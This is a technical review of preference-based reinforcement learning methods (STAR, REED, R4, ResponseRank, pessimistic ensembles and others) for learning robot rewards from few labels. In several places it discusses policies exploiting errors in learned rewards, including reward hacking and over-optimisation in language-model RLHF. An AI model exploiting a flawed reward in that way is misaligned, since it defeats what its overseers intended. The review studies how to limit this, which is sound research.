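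For problems with finitely many states and actions, Bai and colleagues prove that a critic restricted to tried actions converges to values no higher than the ordinary critic's, and that the values are equal when the data include every action in every state. However, neither this restriction nor taking the lower of two critics' estimates can correct for a reward model that overrates a tried action.

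### What STAR achieved

Bai and colleagues tested STAR on 18 tasks. In six of them the robot collected new experience, and a scripted teacher gave 100 labels for the cheetah, button-press and window tasks, 200 for the walker, 1,000 for the four-legged robot and 4,000 for sweeping an object into a hole. The scores below are averages relative to soft actor-critic trained on the true reward, with five runs per task. Meta-Reward-Net (MRN) adjusts the reward model partly according to how well the policy trained on it performs.

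| Method | Locomotion | Manipulation | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PEBBLE (2021) | 0.704 | 0.358 | 0.531 |
| SURF (2022) | 0.550 | 0.309 | 0.430 |
| MRN (2022) | 0.781 | 0.614 | 0.698 |
| STAR (2025) | 0.881 | 1.000 | 0.941 |

STAR's average is 35% higher than MRN's. A manipulation score of 1 means that STAR did as well as training on the true reward, which doesn't always solve the task. In the experiments below, which remove one part of STAR at a time, the full method opened the window in only 65% of trials.

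| Version | Cheetah, return | Window, success | Sweeping, success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full STAR | 713.5 | 65.0% | 81.2% |
| Without the margin cap | 609.2 | 50.0% | 59.7% |
| Without the conservative critic | 579.7 | 41.2% | 51.4% |
| Without either | 491.5 | 10.0% | 41.6% |

STAR's cap and conservative critic both helped on every task, but the critic helped more each time. Adding only the cap raised the return on the cheetah task by 18%. Most of STAR's lead over earlier methods is therefore not evidence about overfitting in the reward model.

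Even an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 improved performance noticeably, while very large values harmed it. Tasks with fewer labels did best with a larger $\varepsilon$, which Bai and colleagues attribute to overfitting fading as labels accumulate. But the tasks with more labels were also harder, so difficulty may explain the pattern instead. STAR's forerunner, SEER, also combined label smoothing with a conservative critic, and complex tasks did better with less smoothing there too (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation*). Testing several values of $\varepsilon$ with different numbers of labels on a single task would separate the two explanations. The STAR paper varied the number of labels on the walker from 100 to 1,000, and STAR led throughout, but the experiment compared whole methods rather than values of $\varepsilon$.

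There is less evidence on accuracy. Besides the plots in which the capped reward followed the true one more closely, Bai and colleagues compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 cheetah states with the true discounted return. The average was 32% too high for SURF, 25% for MRN and 7% for STAR. This comparison requires the learned and true rewards to be on the same scale, but even perfect labels don't determine the learned reward's scale, and smoothing changes it. Some of the improvement could therefore come from smaller rewards.

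The other 12 tasks used fixed datasets and between 100 and 1,000 human labels each. There the gains were modest:

| Tasks | STAR | Best earlier preference method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four maze datasets | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| Four locomotion datasets | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| Four arm datasets | 77.0 | 79.3 |

The paper's headline improvement on the maze and locomotion datasets is 29.7%, but the table implies an improvement of about 4% over DTR, the strongest earlier method on both. All 12 of STAR's scores are identical to SEER's from the year before, so the two papers together provide only one set of offline evidence. Bai and colleagues also used 50 human comparisons per skill to teach a walker to march, a cheetah to prowl and jump, and a hopper to do a backflip, but they show these results only on video.

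### Learning how the robot moves

Labelled clips make up only a tiny share of the robot's experience. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* uses all the recorded steps to train part of the reward network, in a method called REED. It works as follows whenever new labels are due:

1. One small network encodes the state and another encodes the action. A third combines the two codes into a list of features.
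2. A simple layer uses these features to predict the code of the *next* state. Training on all stored experience improves this prediction and needs no labels.
3. A final layer turns the same features into a reward, and the usual Bradley–Terry loss fits it to the comparisons.

Two actions with similar consequences should then have similar features, so a label on one also helps the network predict the reward of the other. The network no longer has to use the 50 labels to learn what the actions do.

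REED has two versions, which score the prediction differently. The *distillation* version scores it by how similar the predicted code is to the real one. The *contrastive* version scores it by how well the model can pick out the real next state from others in the batch.

With 50 scripted labels and ten runs, the contrastive version of REED reached 83% of the performance achieved by training on the true reward on a four-legged robot, and the distillation version reached 66% on a walker. PEBBLE reached 38% and 21% on the same tasks. These percentages are averages over the whole training run, so they reflect how quickly a policy learns as well as how good it becomes, and they aren't comparable with STAR's scores. The next table gives the same measure for other tasks.

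| Task and labels | PEBBLE | SURF | MRN | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker, 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Cheetah, 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Button press, 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.35 | Failed | 0.49 |
| Sweeping, 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.22 | Failed | 0.21 |

The paper summarises its results as REED with 50 labels matching PEBBLE with 500. That holds for the four-legged robot, where PEBBLE scored 0.56 with 500 labels. On the walker, REED with 50 labels came close to PEBBLE's 500-label score of 0.74, but on the cheetah it fell clearly short of PEBBLE's 0.86.

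Two further tests suggest that the gain comes from learning the dynamics. Encoding states and actions separately, without the prediction task, did not help on the walker. On the walker task with camera images and 50 labels, training on a different unlabelled task, recognising altered copies of the same image, gave a score of 0.06, the same as PEBBLE's. REED's two versions scored 0.18 and 0.28.

The failures in the table occurred because successive Meta-World states are very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9. The distillation version can therefore predict perfectly by giving every state the same code and ignoring the action, and a reward based on such features would be the same everywhere. The contrastive version avoids this because it is trained to distinguish states, but its advantage on the arm was smaller. With 20,000 labels on the button press, it scored 0.65, slightly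 below PEBBLE's 0.72.

Wrong labels also limited the benefit. When 10% of the scripted teacher's labels were wrong, both versions of REED fell to a score of 0.44 on the walker with 50 labels, still twice PEBBLE's 0.22.

Policies trained from scratch on REED's frozen rewards give some evidence about over-optimisation. When the rewards for the four-legged robot were trained on more than 200 labels, these policies learned faster than policies trained on the true reward. On the walker, they usually ended slightly below the original policies, as did policies trained on PEBBLE's frozen rewards. The test measured only the true return, so it can't show whether the new policies found behaviour that the learned reward scores too highly.

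Knowledge of the dynamics can't show whether the preferences depend on speed or leg swing if the two always rise together in the labelled clips. Both help predict the cheetah's next state, so good features would represent both.

REED outperformed the methods from 2021 and 2022 on locomotion, but STAR's experiments did not include it, so it is unclear which of the two needs fewer labels. *UBP2* learns a separate dynamics model and plans with it until the label budget runs out, then switches to the learned policy. It succeeded earlier than model-free methods in most tasks. Because the planner also changes which experience the robot collects, this result doesn't show whether UBP2 reduces overfitting.

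### Labels that the model writes itself

SURF, which Park, Seo and colleagues introduced in 2022, enlarges the training set in two ways. It uses the reward model's confident predictions as labels for unlabelled pairs, and it crops the segments in labelled pairs while keeping the original label.

Such *pseudo-labels* can spread what the model has learned to similar clips. They can also entrench its mistakes, because a pseudo-label always agrees with the current prediction, so training on it widens a margin that is already large. For example, a model that has confused leg swing with speed would confidently label more pairs by leg swing. Cropping can also introduce wrong labels. If a clip was preferred because the arm grasps the handle in the last ten steps, the label may be wrong for a crop of the first 40 steps.

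A margin cap can also make pseudo-labels rare. If the program accepts only predictions above 99%, a pair needs a margin of at least 4.60. Training with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ pushes margins toward 2.94, so pairs would rarely qualify.

Independent tests of SURF gave mixed results. In REED's experiments with scripted labels, SURF more than doubled PEBBLE's score on the walker with 50 labels, but on the cheetah with 500 labels it scored 0.56 against PEBBLE's 0.86. In STAR's experiments, SURF did worse than PEBBLE on average, and MRN and STAR did better than both. Extra data of this kind seems to help mainly when labels are very scarce, though this may also depend on the task.

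### Borrowing from earlier tasks

A robot that has already learned to open windows and drawers has data that could help with doors. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, use such data to choose the reward network's starting weights. Their method applies MAML, a *meta-learning* algorithm that searches for weights from which a few training steps fit any of the earlier tasks. With weights $\psi$, comparison data $D_i$ from task $i$ and step sizes $\alpha$ and $\beta$, each update is

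$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta\,\nabla_\psi \sum_i L\big(\psi - \alpha\nabla_\psi L(\psi, D_i),\ D_i\big)$$

The inner expression is one training step on a task, and the outer step changes the starting weights to lower the loss measured after the inner step.

On a new task, the program returns to these starting weights each time labels arrive and retrains on all the labels so far. This probably limits overfitting too, since the margins can't keep growing from one round to the next. When Hejna and Sadigh started from the pre-trained weights but never reset to them, the model did better than PEBBLE but worse than with resets.

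One study pre-trained a reward model on ten Meta-World tasks and tested it on six others, using a scripted teacher to label comparisons and a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest label budgets. The robot arm solved almost all the test tasks with near-perfect success over five runs, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few labels. Halving the budget again barely changed the result on three of the tasks.

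The reduction in labelled comparisons excludes those for the earlier tasks, whose labels came from the tasks' true rewards. A laboratory without such rewards, or trained policies from which to reconstruct them, would have to collect those comparisons first.

Hejna and Sadigh also tested the method with people, who gave about a hundred answers or fewer. Pairs that the ensemble disagreed about often looked identical to people, so the researchers let labellers skip questions and chose more pairs at random. In two Meta-World tasks, people found the questions easier to answer than PEBBLE's, probably because pre-training led the arm to interact with objects early. The method learned to close a window, which PEBBLE could not do at all.

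The door-closing task showed a weakness of the pre-trained reward, which favoured grasping the handle first, as in earlier tasks. PEBBLE made real progress on this task, probably because slamming the arm into the door is enough to close it. Hejna and Sadigh describe the pre-trained reward as over-regularised, and they expect a reward trained from scratch to do better on a task very different from the earlier ones.

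Policies for a real Franka arm were trained in simulation, then evaluated by how far the hand or block ended from its goal. The two reaching errors were 6.1 and 5.6 centimetres, compared with 10.5 and 12.9 for PEBBLE. The errors for pushing a block were 18.8 and 5.6 centimetres, compared with 28.0 and 17.3 for PEBBLE. The 18.8-centimetre pushing error varied widely between starting positions.

STAR and REED learn each task from scratch, so they don't replace this approach. They could in principle be combined with it, but none of the three studies tested this.

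### Rewards from a diffusion model

The diffusion model that Pang and colleagues use to judge single steps adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a state–action pair and tries to predict that noise. Its prediction $\hat\epsilon$ gives the step a score between 0 and 1:

$$D(s,a) = e^{-\|\epsilon - \hat\epsilon\|^2}$$

Training raises this score for steps in preferred segments and lowers it for steps in rejected ones. The reward is then $-\log(1-D)$, averaged over ten noise levels. In a second version, C-DPR, the network predicts the noise twice, once conditioned on the step coming from a preferred segment and once on it coming from a rejected one. The score depends on which condition gives the better prediction.

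The logarithm stretches the top of the range. Raising $D$ from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.12 to the reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.69. This could counteract bunching among the best steps, although Pang and colleagues did not measure the spread of rewards. The loss does not stop the model from memorising the training steps and pushing their scores towards 0 or 1, so changing the model doesn't remove the cause of overfitting.

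On nine locomotion datasets with 2,000 crowd-sourced human comparisons each, the diffusion rewards led to better policies. With IQL, a common offline algorithm, the average score was 72.7 for an ordinary network, 78.8 for the first diffusion version and 79.3 for C-DPR. With another algorithm, TD3+BC, the scores were 45.9, 79.5 and 81.1. The size of the TD3+BC gain is doubtful because the baselines vary so much between runs. A transformer reward model scored 51.8 with TD3+BC in Pang and colleagues' own runs but 71.8 in previously published runs. When Pang and colleagues added C-DPR to DTR, the average rose only from 81.5 to 82.5.

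The test most relevant to scarce labels used random subsets of the comparisons. With IQL, C-DPR scored 65.0 when trained on two comparisons, 81.3 on 50 and 79.3 on all 2,000. Fifty labels may be enough, but Pang and colleagues did not train the ordinary network on two or 50 comparisons. On D4RL data like these, even a poor reward can lead to a fair score.

In the harshest test, the rewards learned from each dataset were frozen and used to train new policies with PPO. This algorithm gathers its own experience, so the policies could reach situations the dataset didn't cover. Each table cell gives the true returns of policies trained on the rewards learned from three datasets.

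| Robot | Ordinary network | Diffusion | C-DPR | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-cheetah | −258, −1,025, −2,570 | −215, 942, −184 | −126, 2,517, −670 | 1,819 |
| Hopper | 966, 241, 888 | 1,666, 1,621, 2,725 | 1,137, 2,297, 2,239 | 1,316 |
| Walker | 94, 352, −6 | 1,030, 1,016, 987 | 1,364, 989, 1,038 | 1,927 |

The diffusion rewards did better in all nine cases, but part of the reason may be their sign. Since $-\log(1-D)$ is never negative, a robot that ends its episode by falling over always loses future reward. The benchmark walker earns 1 per step for staying upright, for up to 1,000 steps, so it could get a return close to 1,000 by doing little more than standing. On the half-cheetah, whose episodes never end early, the diffusion rewards still led to negative returns in four of six cases. Adding a constant to the ordinary network's rewards would show how much of the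 difference is due to the sign.

Pang and colleagues say they don't know why diffusion models do better than the Bradley–Terry approach. They also found gains with scripted labels, so the advantage doesn't depend on inconsistent human labels.

### Several reward models, or a correction to an existing one

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to avoid averaging labels from people who want different things, which is a separate problem from having few labels. It trains several reward networks, called experts, and a router that decides how much weight each expert gets on a given trajectory. An extra loss term keeps the router from relying too heavily on one expert. On D4RL and Meta-World tasks, PrefMoE predicted preferences more robustly and led to more reliable policies than strong single models. With only 100 labels, however, dividing the data among experts could leave each with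 too little to learn from.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses preferences to repair an existing reward function instead of learning the whole task from them. Its method, PBRR, adds two regularisation terms to the usual preference loss. Removing both made training less stable and lowered the true return. Removing only one hurt results only in the pandemic control and glucose monitoring simulations, and the term that mattered more was different in each.

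## Do richer or better-placed labels help more than extra comparisons?

The remedies described so far change how a reward model learns from a given set of choices. Researchers can also collect richer answers, such as ratings, or choose more carefully which clips people see. Choosing clips more carefully has reduced the number of labels needed by the largest amount so far, although on a single simulated task. Richer answers also look promising, but most of the evidence comes from scripted teachers, which are programs with access to each clip's exact quality.

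### What a bare choice leaves out

Suppose a labeller prefers a cheetah running at 4 metres per second to one running at 3, and also prefers it to one lying on its back. Both labels are 1, although the second difference in quality is much larger. The label also doesn't record how good either clip is overall, so a narrow win between two fallen cheetahs gets the same label as a narrow win between two fast ones.

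A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information. A rating on a six-level scale carries up to 2.6 bits and requires only one clip. Sixteen choices carry up to 16 bits, and ranking them by strength of preference, from the clearest win to the narrowest, can add as many as $\log_2(16!) \approx 44$ more bits. These are upper limits, and people's answers carry less because they are noisy.

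### Ranking comparisons by strength

ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, uses the order of strengths but not their sizes. It sorts a group of $k$ comparisons from strongest to weakest and minimises

$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log \frac{e^{\Delta_j}}{1 + \sum_{i=j}^{k} e^{\Delta_i}}$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the margin of the $j$-th comparison in favour of the clip that won. The 1 in the denominator acts as an imaginary comparison with a margin of zero at the bottom of the ranking, so the loss also penalises a margin with the wrong sign. With one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss.

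Two comparisons are enough to show the difference:

| Margin of the clear win | Margin of the narrow win | Bradley–Terry loss | ResponseRank loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.36 | 2.22 |

If the total margin across two comparisons is fixed, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the two margins are equal. The ResponseRank loss is lower when the clear win gets the larger margin.

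The new loss doesn't remove the cause of overconfidence. Once all margins are positive and in the right order, doubling them lowers the loss again, so no finite margins minimise it either. It may do more against mid-range collapse. If each of 16 comparisons has a margin 2.94 larger than the next, the strongest has a margin of 47, or 0.94 per step over 50 steps, compared with the 0.059 per step needed for 95% confidence in a single choice.

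Kaufmann's group tested the method on artificial items over 100 runs with only 50 comparisons. With noise-free strengths, accuracy rose from 77.7% to 82.1%, and the correlation between true and predicted differences rose from 0.53 to 0.67. With the noisiest simulated response times, accuracy rose only from 76.3% to 77.7%. Shuffling the noise-free strengths lowered accuracy to 69.0%, which was worse than using no strengths.

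The control experiments had far more labels. A scripted teacher compared 5,000 pairs of 50-step segments, of which 4,000 were for training and 1,000 for validation. It also supplied the true difference in return, which put the comparisons in order within random groups of 16. New policies then trained on the frozen rewards. Each cell gives the Bradley–Terry result first and ResponseRank second, averaged over five runs:

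| Task | Validation accuracy | Final true return | Highest true return in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-cheetah | 0.995 / 0.998 | 5,084 / 5,345 | 5,307 / 5,624 |
| Swimmer | 0.948 / 0.979 | 21 / 168 | 44 / 176 |
| Walker | 0.996 / 1.000 | 2,532 / 2,364 | 2,961 / 3,742 |
| Merging onto a motorway | 0.845 / 0.843 | 11.6 / 12.1 | 12.1 / 12.4 |

The accuracies barely differ, but most of the policies are better. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the rewards are better *shaped*, meaning they guide a poor policy towards a good one more steadily. The merging task fits this explanation best, because ResponseRank had almost the same accuracy there but led to better policies at all four levels of label noise. However, Kaufmann and colleagues didn't measure shape, and many of the differences are within the margin of error. The Swimmer result in particular varied greatly between runs.

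On the walker, the ResponseRank policies fell 37% from their average peak, from 3,742 to 2,364, while the Bradley–Terry policies fell 14%. This could be over-optimisation or ordinary training instability. Training a policy on the true reward, or plotting the learned return, would help distinguish the two.

These experiments are also weak evidence about label scarcity, since a plain Bradley–Terry model trained on 4,000 labels already ordered over 99% of pairs correctly on two of the three robots. And a real labeller can't report an exact difference in return.

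With human data from a language task, the results depended heavily on the source of the strength signal. The Bradley–Terry model scored 52.6 on a benchmark. Ranking by response time lowered the score to 47.2, but the annotators had also filled in other fields, which probably obscured how long they took to choose. Ranking by stated strength ("slight" or "clear") gave 53.2, an insignificant gain, and ranking by agreement among four annotators gave 55.6.

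### Ratings instead of choices

In R4, the method of Kharyal and colleagues, people rate one clip at a time. Each training step draws one clip $\tau_i$ from each of $n$ rating classes, numbered from 0 for the worst, and ranks the clips by predicted return. The loss is the mean squared difference between rank and rating:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big(\hat R(\tau_i) - i\big)^2$$

Suppose the ratings are 0 for a fallen cheetah, 1 for a stumbling one and 2 for a running one. If the model places the fallen cheetah above the stumbling one, the predicted ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and the loss is $(1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67$. Ordinary ranks change in jumps, so they provide no gradient for training. R4 therefore uses *soft ranks*, which change smoothly when predicted returns are close together.

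Once the returns are in the right order and far enough apart, the soft ranks equal the ordinary ones and the loss is exactly zero. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this loss therefore reaches its minimum at finite rewards and stops pushing clips apart.

Kharyal's group proves that a reward minimises the loss if and only if it correctly orders every pair of clips from different classes. The proof assumes error-free ratings, exact soft ranks, and a model that can represent the true reward. A second version allows soft-rank errors of up to 0.37 of a rank with six classes. But many rewards can order the clips correctly. For example, if faster cheetahs in the rated clips always swing their legs more widely, a reward for leg swing does so too.

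R4 also discards some of the information about absolute quality. Only ranks enter the loss, so adding a constant to every predicted return does not change it. The ratings still place two bad clips below every good one, which labelling the two bad clips as tied would not do. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) keeps more of the absolute information by giving each rating a numerical target. With 2,000 synthetic ratings in place of human ones, its method beat an earlier rating-based method, RbRL, on six control tasks. The best number of rating levels varied by task.

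R4's main tests used scripted ratings or comparisons, with five runs per task. The table gives average final returns for R4, three methods that learn from pairwise comparisons, and RbRL. QPA, from *Query-Policy Misalignment*, selects clips from recent policies for labelling.

| Task | R4 | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | RbRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheetah, run | 748 | 464 | 496 | 502 | 111 |
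| Walker, walk | 737 | 246 | 367 | 627 | 77 |
| Walker, stand | 594 | 154 | 293 | 215 | 239 |
| Four-legged robot, walk | 501 | 107 | 142 | 59 | 438 |
| Four-legged robot, run | 451 | 215 | 120 | 63 | 467 |
| Humanoid, stand | 537 | 30 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

R4 beat the pairwise methods on every task, but the evidence that it learned faster is weaker. Kharyal and colleagues report significantly faster learning than all four baselines on three tasks, but only the humanoid result meets their corrected threshold of $p < 0.0125$ when the methods are compared by area under the learning curve.

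The budget counted one rating as equal to one comparison, although a comparison requires watching two clips. The scripted ratings were also fine-grained, with 16 levels at first and 10 later for the walking task. A 16-level rating carries up to 4 bits about one clip, while a choice between two clips carries up to 1 bit, so the rating's maximum is eight times as high per clip watched. The experiment therefore shows the value of detailed, accurate ratings but can't separate it from the value of R4's loss.

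As with ResponseRank, more accurate ranking doesn't fully explain the better policies. On the cheetah, R4's policy had a higher return than PEBBLE's, even though R4's reward ranked trajectories less accurately (an alignment score of 0.60 against 0.88, where 1 is perfect). The scores come from trajectories seen during training, so they may not cover the same behaviour for both methods.

Eight people also took part in a user study, each giving 100 ratings for a reaching arm (seven people), a hopper (six people) or both. R4 reached an average return of 1,410 on the hopper, compared with 724 for RbRL, and −28 on the reaching task, compared with −45. Participants reported a low workload. But no participants compared pairs, so the study doesn't show that people teach a robot better with ratings than with comparisons.

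The participants chose their own scales, with 4 to 12 levels, and sometimes put only one clip in a class. R4 draws a clip from every class at each step, so a clip alone in its class would appear in every draw. With few ratings, a single misjudged clip could therefore strongly influence the reward.

### Comparing whole groups of clips

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) let people compare groups of clips. The screen shows all the recent clips in a tree, grouped by similar behaviour. The person picks two branches, removes any clips that don't belong, and says which group is better. If the groups have 8 and 5 clips, the program turns this answer into 8 pairwise labels. Using all 40 possible pairs often led to policies that stopped improving too early.

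The researchers taught three behaviours that had no reward function. A half-cheetah learned to stand up using 601 preferences, which took about 35 minutes to give. A walker learned to do the splits using 616 preferences given in 40 minutes, and a hopper learned a double backflip using 1,032 given in 34 minutes.

Labels derived from one answer aren't independent, so 8 of them provide less information than 8 separate choices. Experiments with simulated labellers on six tasks confirmed this. When the program chose which clips to compare and every method received the same number of preferences, the normalised final return averaged 0.58 for pairs and about 0 for groups. When the number of preferences wasn't held equal, groups produced about three times as many, and their average return was higher than that of pairs, but the difference was not significant.

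In a study with ten experts, each person spent 21 minutes on each interface. They gave 86.7% more preferences with the group interface and made slightly fewer mistakes (10.8% against 12.8%), but found it harder to use. The average return rose from 648 to 1,043, but with only ten people this difference was not statistically significant.

### Choosing which clips to show

The usual rule is to request labels for pairs on which the reward models in an ensemble disagree. This misses mistakes that the models share, and it can select pairs that look identical to people. The models may also disagree about behaviour that the policy no longer produces.

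Coverage of the whole range of quality may matter more. If every label only ranks standing above lying down, a robot may learn to stand still. It also needs to learn that crawling forward is better than lying still. In the simulations by Kompatscher and colleagues, one labeller chose groups that spread evenly from the worst behaviour to the best. With the number of preferences held equal, training on its preferences gave an average normalised return of 0.92. This was significantly higher than with groups chosen by disagreement (about 0), but not significantly higher than with pairs (0.58). The labeller picked its groups using their true returns, whereas a person would have to judge the clips by eye.

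Another approach, used by QPA, is to ask about the current policy's behaviour, where an error in the reward does the most immediate damage. In the R4 experiments, QPA scored higher than PEBBLE on the cheetah and both walker tasks but lower on the four-legged robot and the humanoid. QPA also changes which experience the critic trains on, so these results don't isolate the effect of the questions. Asking only about the current policy also has a drawback. McKinney and colleagues found that new policies did worse when most of the labels described the behaviour of a policy that already ran well.

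UBP2 also changes what the robot does, to produce more informative clips to label. While labels remain, it plans optimistically, favouring behaviour whose reward is uncertain. In the earlier example of three reward models, the unfamiliar gait averaged 0.1 with wide disagreement, and the familiar one averaged 0.8 with little. If the planner adds two standard deviations to each average, the scores become 1.3 and 1.0, so the robot tries the unfamiliar gait and a labeller can judge it.

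An optimism bonus is useful only while new labels can correct the reward. Once the reward is fixed, the bonus sends the robot towards behaviour that the models may overrate. UBP2 avoids this because it stops planning when the labels run out.

### Several rounds of fresh labels

The clearest measurements of how repeated labelling affects over-optimisation come from language models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used a large reward model in place of human judgement over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, the large model labelled pairs of answers, and a new reward model and policy trained on the results.

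After the first round, hard optimisation drove the true score below zero. By the fourth round, the true score stayed positive even far from the starting policy, and the gap between learned and true reward had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Part of the benefit came from which answers were labelled. A reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons did much better than the first-round model, also trained on 1,000. Training on all 4,000 did better still. The experiment didn't include a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons of the starting policy's answers, so we can't tell how much better four rounds are than one batch of the same total size.

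The policy's starting point mattered too. The most reliable method restarted from the original policy each round. Policies carried over from the previous round often failed to recover once they had over-optimised, even though their reward model had improved.

Labelling the latest behaviour helped Bakshi and Bose but not Tien and colleagues. This could be partly because Tien's group kept training the same policy through all 50 rounds, whereas Bakshi and Bose's planner starts from the same cloned policy every time. The tasks also differed, so a fair test would repeat Tien's experiment with a fresh policy in each round.

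### Do results from scripted teachers carry over to people?

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated walker to stand, walk and run with labels from either a scripted teacher or a crowd. For the crowd labels, fifty people judged each pair and the majority answer became the label. Each policy received 100 labels in each of ten rounds, the last after 190,000 of its 500,000 training steps. The table gives the true return as a share of the return from training on the true reward, with the crowd first and the scripted teacher second.

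| Stage | Stand | Walk | Run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the first round, same pairs | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 1.01 / 0.96 |
| Average up to the last round | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.42 |
| Average after the last round | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

The crowd's labels were more useful at first, when the walker moved almost at random. The two sets of labels then gave nearly equal results until labelling stopped. After that, the scripted teacher's labels gave better results on every task, most clearly on standing. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people find it harder to guide a policy once its behaviour is close to the target. Random mistakes by individuals can't account for much of the gap, because taking the majority vote of 50 people removes most of them.

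The gap opened when the reward became fixed, so part of it may come from policies starting to exploit errors in the crowd's reward that further labels would have corrected. Part may also come from the measure, which favours the scripted teacher because the same reward function produced that teacher's labels and scored the policies. The crowd taught the "walking" policy to run, with both feet off the ground at times, and people may have preferred that.

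Experiments with scripted teachers are therefore a reasonable guide to early training, but they probably overstate how well human labels can refine a policy. This matters most for methods that rely on fine distinctions, such as exact preference strengths or 16-level ratings.

Keeping only the pairs on which the crowd strongly agreed did not meaningfully improve the policies. Bakshi and Bose found that removing the pairs people called ties made planning worse. Agreement seems more useful for ranking pairs by strength of preference, as ResponseRank does, than for deciding which pairs to discard.

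### Cost per label

In the artificial test with 50 comparisons, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model with only 61–83% of the data, so one label with a strength rating was worth about 1.2 to 1.6 plain labels. Asking for strength therefore saves time only if it adds less than 20–60% to the time per label. Pressing a "slight" or "clear" button probably adds less than that, but that signal hardly helped. Agreement among four annotators let ResponseRank match Bradley–Terry with about 30% fewer pairs, but each pair then needs four judgements, which makes 2.8 times as many judgements overall. Using agreement makes sense mainly when the extra judgements already exist.

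How much time group comparisons save depends on the baseline. The three demonstrations produced between 15 and 30 preferences a minute, but Christiano and colleagues collected 900 ordinary comparisons for a backflip in less than an hour, also at least 15 a minute. The expert study is a fairer comparison because the same people used both interfaces. In that study, group comparisons produced nearly twice as many labels in the same time.

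Ratings require half as many clips as comparisons, but a person may take longer to rate a clip than to pick the better of two. R4's user study took about an hour, including instructions and practice, with up to 274 clips to rate. Timing the same people on both tasks, and training a policy on each set of answers, would show whether ratings save effort.

Placing labels better takes no extra work per label, but someone has to be available while the robot trains. In the expert study of group comparisons, every three minutes of labelling led to about two minutes of waiting while the models retrained. Still, on the drawer task, labelling the planner's own behaviour and using a cautious ensemble worked as well as collecting about four times as many labels.

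## Which limits on the optimiser prevent exploitation of the learned reward?

A learned reward contains some errors even when people choose the labels carefully, so researchers also limit how far the optimiser can exploit them. They lower the reward where its predictions seem uncertain, penalise the policy for moving away from known behaviour, or start from a hand-written reward and learn only a correction to it. Each limit can also block real improvements, because a gait better than any in the labelled clips is also unfamiliar.

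### Pessimistic ensembles

An ensemble of $K$ reward models gives each behaviour $K$ scores, which must be combined into a single reward for the controller, usually by taking the mean. Pessimistic rules lower the reward where the models disagree, either by taking the minimum score or by subtracting a multiple of the spread from the mean. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of all three rules in language models to Coste and colleagues (2024), who found that the two pessimistic rules reduced exploitation of the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions the same year, but warned that the members of an ensemble can fail in the same way, and that the minimum can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

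Suppose three reward models score four cheetah gaits:

| Gait | True reward per step | Learned scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady run | 0.30 | 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kicking on the spot | 0 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Faster run | 0.40 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Swinging its legs on its back | 0 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

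The mean ranks kicking above the steady run, and both pessimistic rules correct this. But they also rank the steady run above the faster one, so they block a real improvement that no labelled clip shows. None of the rules helps with the last gait. If leg swing rose with speed in every labelled clip, all three models may have learned to reward leg swing, so their scores for this gait would not differ.

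Models trained on the same labels usually share part of their error. Suppose each model's error has standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The disagreement between the models reflects only the part they don't share, and is typically $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$. Averaging the models doesn't remove the shared part. With three models and a correlation of 0.9, the disagreement is $0.32\sigma$ but the error of their mean is $0.97\sigma$, three times as large. Adding more models can't reduce that error below $\sigma\sqrt{\rho}$, or $0.95\sigma$ here. In Bakshi and Bose's planning experiments, disagreement similarly understated the error by a factor of up to 2.8.

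Disagreement between the reward models in an ensemble can also be meaningless, because comparisons do not determine each model's additive constant. If one model scores everything 0.3 lower than the others, the minimum nearly always comes from that model, and the ensemble protects little better than a single network. Subtracting each model's average reward before taking the minimum avoids this.

### One formula for the three rules

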